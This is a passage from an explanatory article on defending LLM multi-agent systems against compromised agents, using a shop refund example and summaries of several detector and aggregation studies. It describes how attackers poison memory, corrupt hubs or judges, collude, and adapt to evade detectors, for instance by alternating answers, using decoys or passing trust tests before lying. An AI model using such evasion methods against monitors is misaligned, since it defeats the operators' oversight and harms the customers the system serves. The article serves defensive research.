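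A defender can reduce the expected loss by randomizing which channel to guard. Suppose there are two channels and one guard that always works. A false message costs the shop $1,000 on the first channel and $600 on the second. If the defender always guards the first, an attacker who knows this uses the second, and the shop loses $600. If the defender chooses by coin toss each time, the attacker does best on the first channel, and the expected loss is $500. If the defender guards the first channel 62.5% of the time, the expected loss is $375 on either channel, so an attacker who knows the odds gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

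Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to the odds of protecting each target and the attacker observes those odds before choosing one. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, note that US air marshals, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have scheduled patrols this way. They propose the same approach for auditing AI systems but report no experiments with it. The defender must also estimate the loss from an attack on each target, which is much harder for an agent's messages than in a two-channel example. Kim and colleagues argue that assuming a well-informed attacker is cautious, because a plan that works when part of it leaks should also work when nothing does.

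The ranking can help an attacker. Across eight layouts and five models, attacks on the two highest-ranked channels succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels and about 26% for the two lowest-ranked. The advantage disappeared when the attacker could corrupt five channels, because two of the layouts have no more than five. Li and colleagues conclude that operators should treat a deployed ranking as security-sensitive.

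Keeping the test results private helps even if the attacker already knows the communication graph, as the paper assumes, because most of the ranking's accuracy came from the test runs, which an outsider would find hard to repeat. The defender still needs to randomize which agents are guarded, because an attacker who sees some messages fail and others get through could work out where the guards are.

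### What hardening an agent involves

Hardening an agent means giving attackers fewer ways to reach it and limiting what it can do if they succeed. The choice of agent depends on the harm. Against a worm, the hubs come first. Against a wrong decision, the agents to harden are the one that decides and any that supply facts nobody else can check. Against theft, it is the agent that can pay. The supervisor in the refund system is both a hub and the agent that decides, so it shows most of what is involved:

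| Measure | For the refund supervisor | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less outside text | It receives the purchase date and the return rule in fixed fields, and never the customer's own letter | A false date fits the field as well as a true one |
| Fewer permissions | It can approve or refuse this refund, but cannot edit records or move money | It can still approve the wrong refund |
| Checks on its messages | A program compares each approval with the purchase record before the transaction agent acts | The record itself may be false |
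| Human approval | A member of staff confirms refunds above a set amount | The person may see only the supervisor's summary |

The first two measures do not depend on the agent recognizing an attack. Jing and colleagues argue that safety improves when the surrounding software, rather than written instructions, enforces such boundaries. They recommend keeping outside text separate from instructions, giving each tool a narrow purpose, and separating planning from action so that something can stop a bad decision before it takes effect. An agent should also weigh messages from other agents rather than treat them as commands. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that systems should record the source of each saved note, which would help an operator find everything that a poisoned source has affected.

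*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that narrow permissions add coordination work and can break a long task if the system wrongly blocks an agent partway through. These problems are probably worst at a hub, because so many other agents wait for its output.

A digital signature confirms who sent a message but not whether it is true. Comparing several sources can detect a lie, but according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), this works only if more than half of them are honest.

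A check that works well against one attack can also fail against another. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested four defences under the same conditions: security instructions, a monitor that judges each action on its own, a guardian agent that also considers past actions, and a design that isolates untrusted text. On coding tasks, the monitor and the guardian each cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. Neither gave measurable protection when agents colluded, and none of the four defences worked against every attack. The compromised agent's attacks did not adapt to the defence, so an attacker who adapts might do better.

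The *Systematic Survey* recommends mandatory human review of irreversible actions. Reviewing only these actions keeps the workload manageable, but the reviewer needs to see the original evidence. A reviewer who reads only "bought 20 days ago, within the return window" will approve the late jacket return, just as the supervisor did.

### The risk of one trusted hub

Hardening a hub makes it less likely to fail, but if it fails anyway, it does as much damage as before. The damage may even be greater, because people who believe the hub is safe have less reason to check its work. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reports that, in experiments with five model families, adding honest agents reduced an attacker's success but did not fully overcome the advantage of controlling the hub.

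*MAS-Shield* builds in this kind of trust to save time. When the auditors approve a central agent's output, the system skips the agents that supplied its information and moves on to the next central agent. If the auditors approve an output by mistake, the system doesn't check the agents that contributed to it.

An auditor can become a weak point. Wang and colleagues tested a defence that relies on a single judge and let the attacker compromise that judge. Compared with having no defence, the compromised judge lowered accuracy under attack from 68.7% to 59.8% in the star layout and from 67.9% to 51.5% in the chain. When they chose the compromised auditors at random, the single judge was useful, with accuracy between 83% and 86% across the layouts. A single judge can therefore be a good defence when the attacker cannot choose which agent to compromise, but it can reduce accuracy when the attacker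 can target the judge.

*MAS-Shield* draws its first-stage auditors at random and sends disputed cases to a panel, so it doesn't rely on one judge. Its guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of the auditors are malicious. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 88% to 91% for it on the same questions. These figures are identical to two decimal places whether the attacker targets an auditor or compromises auditors at random. They may therefore not come from separate runs, which makes the comparison with the single judge less certain.

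A defender could instead make the system depend less on its hub. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this can help. An attacker who knew which two channels were protected succeeded up to 97% of the time in the sparse layouts, but only about 14% in the hybrid layout and 7% in the mesh. Some of that difference arises because three corrupted channels are a smaller share of a dense network. A compromised agent could send the same lie along all of its channels, so a dense layout may protect less against that kind of attack.

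In the refund system, the transaction agent could look up the purchase date itself before paying. An attacker would then have to deceive two agents. If each had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, both would be compromised only 1% of the time. If both agents run on the same model or read the same poisoned record, the chances are not independent, so the second check may add very little protection. The check also gives the agent that moves the money access to customers' purchase records, a permission it did not need before.

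## What limits the damage when an important agent is compromised anyway?

A defender may harden the wrong agent or fail to keep an attacker out of the right one. The damage then depends on how the rest of the system treats the compromised agent's messages. The system can cut the agent off, give its messages less weight, or outvote it. These defenses require something to compare the agent with, so they work best when several agents can answer the same question. A fact that only one agent holds, such as the jacket's purchase date, is much harder to protect.

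### Finding the compromised agent from its messages

G-Safeguard, a detector from 2025, looks for unusual nodes in the message graph. It converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model that combines each node's data with its neighbours' data, then estimates which agents are compromised. The network is trained on past attacks with labelled compromised agents. When it flags an agent, the system deletes that agent's links and the others keep working.

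Defenders rarely have such labels, and nobody has them for a new kind of attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore built a detector that learns only from ordinary conversations:

1. It represents each agent by the meaning of its reply, the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole system.
2. During training, it adds random noise to some agents' data to imitate an attack, and learns to separate those agents from the rest.
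3. In use, it gives each agent a suspicion score and cuts off the agents with the highest scores.

The score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the detector's representation of agent i, sim is the similarity between two representations, and N is the number of agents. The agent that least resembles the others gets the highest score.

In the main tests, the attacker controlled three agents in each system, and all agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One attack made the compromised agents argue for wrong answers to commonsense questions. Another gave them false memories, and G-Safeguard faced it after training only on the first kind. The table shows attack success rates after three rounds of messages:

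| Layout | Wrong answers: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | False memories: no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Tree | 33.0% | 18.7% | 24.0% | 21.3% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Star | 50.3% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Random | 42.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

G-Safeguard did better than BlindGuard against the attack it had trained on, while BlindGuard did at least as well against the unfamiliar one. In the star network, G-Safeguard perfectly separated the compromised agents from the others in the first attack, yet the attack success rate was still 19%. Some of that is probably ordinary error, because the undefended system got 10% of these questions wrong without an attacker.

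The star was the most vulnerable layout in the first attack. Miao and colleagues explain that if the detector misses one compromised leaf, the leaf can mislead the centre, which then passes the falsehood to everyone else. But routing all messages through the centre also helps the defender. BlindGuard lowered the attack's success rate by 28 points in the star, compared with 9 to 19 points in the other layouts. In one case, BlindGuard wrongly flagged an honest centre that a leaf had misled. Cutting the centre's outgoing links still stopped the wrong answer from spreading, because the leaves had no other route to one another.

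That mistake was harmless because every leaf agent could answer the question alone. In the refund system, cutting off the supervisor would stop the false approval along with every legitimate refund.

With BlindGuard, three rounds took 0.56 minutes instead of 0.53, and accuracy without an attack fell by less than two points. It had an advantage in the main tests, however, because it flagged exactly three agents, the true number of attackers. When it instead flagged every agent above a fixed score, the success rate of false memories in the star rose from 9.3% to 15.7%.

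Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew roughly how the detector works. They gave the compromised agents the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while defending a wrong one. These attacks succeeded 21% to 28% of the time, about as often as ordinary ones. In another attack, a decoy agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. With BlindGuard, that attack succeeded 17% of the time in the star network, compared with 36% without a defence.

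The detector was worse at catching lies that stayed on topic. In one example, some compromised agents raised plausible doubts about a probability question and escaped detection, while honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style looked suspicious. Both problems could be worse in the refund system, because a false purchase date looks like any other database report and agents with different jobs naturally write different things.

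### Repairing the agents it misled

Cutting off an attacker may not correct the agents it has already misled. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call an agent infected if the attacker doesn't control it but it has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In one experiment, attackers acted for a single round. Two rounds later, attack success was 30% higher for attacks through tools, and 11% higher for poisoned memory, when the defence dealt only with the attackers.

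INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It tracks how an agent's messages change between rounds, because an infected agent starts out honest. It also uses the graph, because an infection must come from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbours, either the detection is a false alarm or the detector has missed an attacker or infected agent among the neighbours.

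The system then replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to remove false content from infected agents' replies. This preserves the links that G-Safeguard would delete.

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard and with the "Challenger" and "Inspector" of Huang and colleagues. The figures are the percentages of agents that gave wrong or malicious responses after three rounds in random layouts:

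| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: wrong answers | Tools | Memory | Qwen3-235B: wrong answers | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 67.5% | 38.3% | 79.3% | 14.3% | 44.0% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 27.7% | 28.0% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 54.3% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 24.3% | 25.5% | 76.3% | 4.7% | 34.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 13.1% | 18.0% | 26.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 8.7% |

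INFA-Guard did best among these defences, though AgentSafe held tool attacks on Qwen3 to 0.3%. The Inspector more than halved the rate of wrong answers with GPT-4o-mini but barely changed it with Qwen3, so a defence that works on one model may fail on another.

INFA-Guard used 7% to 9% more tokens than an undefended system. Like G-Safeguard, it needs labelled attacks for training, and it cannot act until the agents have exchanged at least one round of messages. None of the attacks in the table adapted to the detector.

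Replacing an agent with a copy of another also works only if the two can do the same job. If the refund system replaced its database agent with a copy of the policy agent, no agent could look up purchase dates. A fresh database agent could look them up, but it would read the same poisoned record.

### Scoring agents by their effect on the answer

How closely an agent resembles the group is only indirect evidence of whether it is doing harm. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead works backwards from the final answer to estimate what each agent contributed to it.

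A separate language model rates every message by the receiver's reply: 1 if the reply agrees with it, 0 if the message contributed little, and −1 if the reply contradicts it. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the system's final answer and −1 otherwise. In earlier rounds, its score depends on the agents that received its message:

S(i) = (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ S(j)

Here kᵢ is the number of receivers, gᵢⱼ is the rating of the message from i to j, and S(j) is the receiver's score in the next round. The method averages each agent's scores over all rounds. It flags an agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5, out of a possible 2, and removes that agent's messages.

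Suppose five agents discuss the jacket for two rounds, and each writes to all the others. Four say "refuse", a compromised one says "approve", and the system refuses. The attacker scores −1 in the last round because its answer lost, and −1 in the first round because four agents with scores of 1 contradicted it. The honest agents score 1 in both rounds. The gap between the attacker's score and theirs is 2, and the method flags the attacker.

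Now suppose the attacker convinces all four agents in the second round. Everyone scores 1 in that round. In the first round, the attacker scores 1 for its successful message, and the honest agents score −1 because everyone later rejected what they said. The attacker averages 1 and the others average 0, so the gap is only 1 and the attacker escapes. In this example, the gap would reach 1.5 only if the honest agents held out until the fourth round, although Wu and colleagues argue that successful attackers stand out too.

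They tested the method on GPT-4o with 500 multiple-choice questions in five subjects. The table compares answer accuracy in a flat group of five agents with accuracy in a hierarchy, in which two evaluators comment on the work of five others:

| Condition | Flat group | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 83.7% | 85.5% |
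| Attack, contribution scoring | 85.4% | 87.5% |

A single GPT-4o agent got 83.3% right. The undefended groups did worse than that, and the groups that used contribution scoring did only 2 to 4 points better than the single agent. For questions that one model can answer, using a single agent may be the simpler protection.

Contribution scoring identified the attackers in 91% of cases in the flat group and 93% in the hierarchy. It added 9% to 11% to the running time, and in a separate test without an attack it changed accuracy by at most two points. It was also good at catching an attacker that copied other agents' messages with small changes of meaning. Under that attack, the flat group's accuracy was 90% with contribution scoring, 81% with G-Safeguard and 74% without a defence.

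The rater is an obvious target. When Wu and colleagues made compromised nodes reverse ratings, so that disagreement looked like agreement, accuracy fell by only two points in each structure. They attribute the small drop to the comparison with the majority, which a few false ratings cannot overturn. An attacker who controlled the whole rater could do much more damage. In the first refund example, reversing every rating would give all five agents an average of 0, and the method would flag nobody.

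When compromised agents also knew the layout, the scoring method and their neighbours' current scores, they could hide by alternating between right and wrong answers. The method identified them in 81% to 82% of cases, but accuracy stayed at 83% in the flat group and 85% in the hierarchy. Accuracy held up partly because the method also cut off agents that were easy to mislead, which limited the spread of wrong answers even when it missed the attacker.

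None of this helps if the supervisor and the other agents all accept the false purchase date, because then no reply contradicts it and the database agent's score looks like the other agents' scores.

### Giving less weight to agents that fail tests

A system's owner can use questions with known answers to detect a compromised agent, even one that the whole group believes. In the trust defence from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the owner asks each agent ten such questions before work begins and sets its trust weight to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The owner attaches this weight to the agent's messages and tells the agents that receive them to follow highly trusted agents instead of a simple majority.

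A second version has no warm-up. Every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of the questions the agents work on. Abedini and colleagues tested both versions against an attacker that always lies. They also tested an attacker that answers the warm-up questions honestly and lies afterwards. The attack success rates are averages over an attacker at the hub of a star, at a leaf, and in a fully connected network:

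| Model | No defence | Updates only | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, informed attacker | Warm-up and updates, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against the simple attacker, but the informed attacker exploited it by earning a high weight, which it then kept permanently. The other agents had instructions to follow the attacker. Continued updates repaired much of this damage, but for three of the five models the informed attacker still did better against the combined defence than the simple attacker did against no defence. Updates alone also made MiniMax more vulnerable.

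The Friedkin-Johnsen model suggests that lower trust should help least against a compromised hub, because the leaves have no other source. They might still keep their own view if they give the hub a low weight. The published rates combine all positions in the network, so they don't show how well the defence works at the hub.

The main drawback is the need for known answers. The second version needs them for a fifth of the real work, and an owner who already had those answers would not need agents to do that work. Ten questions are also a small sample. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of getting six or fewer correct, which would cut its weight from 0.64 to 0.36 or less.

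In the refund system, the owner could plant test purchases with known dates and see whether the database agent reports them correctly. An attacker who altered only the jacket's record would pass every such test. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may want to influence only decisions that the test questions don't cover.

### Choosing an answer that a minority cannot control

A system can also limit an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), a manager gives each subtask to several agents with the same role, and a rule called SecMAS selects one of their answers.

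The rule measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning. If a group has m agents and at most f are malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. The manager uses the answer with the highest score.

With ten agents, two of them assumed malicious, the rule scores each answer by adding up its six highest similarities to other answers. Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to the attacker's, and both malicious agents submit the same lie. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The lie scores only 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 because it has one close match. If the attacker controlled five of the ten agents, the lie would win by 5.0 to 4.6.

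Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. In essence, if every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct one, the selected answer has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1))

For ten agents and two attackers, C² is about 10. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.99 to the correct one, the selected answer is therefore guaranteed a similarity of only about 0.90. The formula also requires at least six agents to tolerate two attackers.

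Similarity of meaning can be a poor standard for deciding a refund. "Bought 20 days ago" and "bought 40 days ago" may score as almost identical, although only one of them allows the refund. The guarantee does not rule out choosing the wrong statement, even if a large majority of honest agents makes that unlikely.

The tests covered 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, and the attacker controlled two agents in one group. Attacks on other ways of combining answers succeeded up to 100% of the time. When the manager simply summarised all the answers, even an attacker who didn't know the rule for combining answers, the manager's model or the honest answers spoiled 61% of the news tasks. Almost no attack on SecMAS succeeded, even when the attacker knew all three and tailored its answers to the rule.

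Wang and colleagues report that SecMAS performs about as well as the other rules when there is no attack. The larger drawback is that using ten agents for a job one could do takes about ten times as many model calls. A shop might accept that for expensive refunds but not for every returned jacket. The method also assumes that the orchestrator is honest, so it offers no protection if the attacker controls that agent.

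### Separate sources and separate powers

If the attacker has changed the jacket's purchase date in the shop's records, ten database agents will all report 20 days and SecMAS will select that answer. For a serious decision, a second source therefore helps more than a second agent. The shop could compare its own record with the card company's record of the payment, so an attacker would have to falsify records at both organisations.

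This takes an extra lookup and creates some false alarms. Suppose each source is wrong by accident 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the shop requires two sources to agree, about 2% of honest requests will go to staff. With three sources and a majority vote, accidental errors would produce a wrong date at most 0.03% of the time, and an attacker who controlled one source could not decide the result alone. But an attacker who knows the rule can look for an error the sources share, such as a payment date they all copied from the same system.

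Designers can also divide powers between agents. No agent should be able to both read customers' letters and make payments. The customer-facing agent could read the letters and pass the transaction agent only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A hostile instruction in a letter would then have no direct way to reach the transaction agent. If the customer-facing agent could also send free text, the separation might fail, as Zha and Wang's worm tests suggest.

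Fixed fields also discard useful information. A customer may have a good explanation for a late return that fits none of the listed reasons, so a person would have to handle the case.

Dividing the work can create a different weakness. Specialists may carry out a harmful request because each sees only a harmless-looking part of it, as in the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues. The shop could add an agent that reads the whole request and can stop it, but cannot approve or pay anything. This would add a model call to every request. The letter could mislead this agent too, but at worst the agent would block a legitimate refund or fail to stop a bad one.

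There is little evidence that such designs work against informed attackers, since the compromised agent in *ORBIT* did not adapt its attacks to the design tested there. Unlike a detector, though, separation doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows that the transaction agent never sees customers' letters still cannot write to it.
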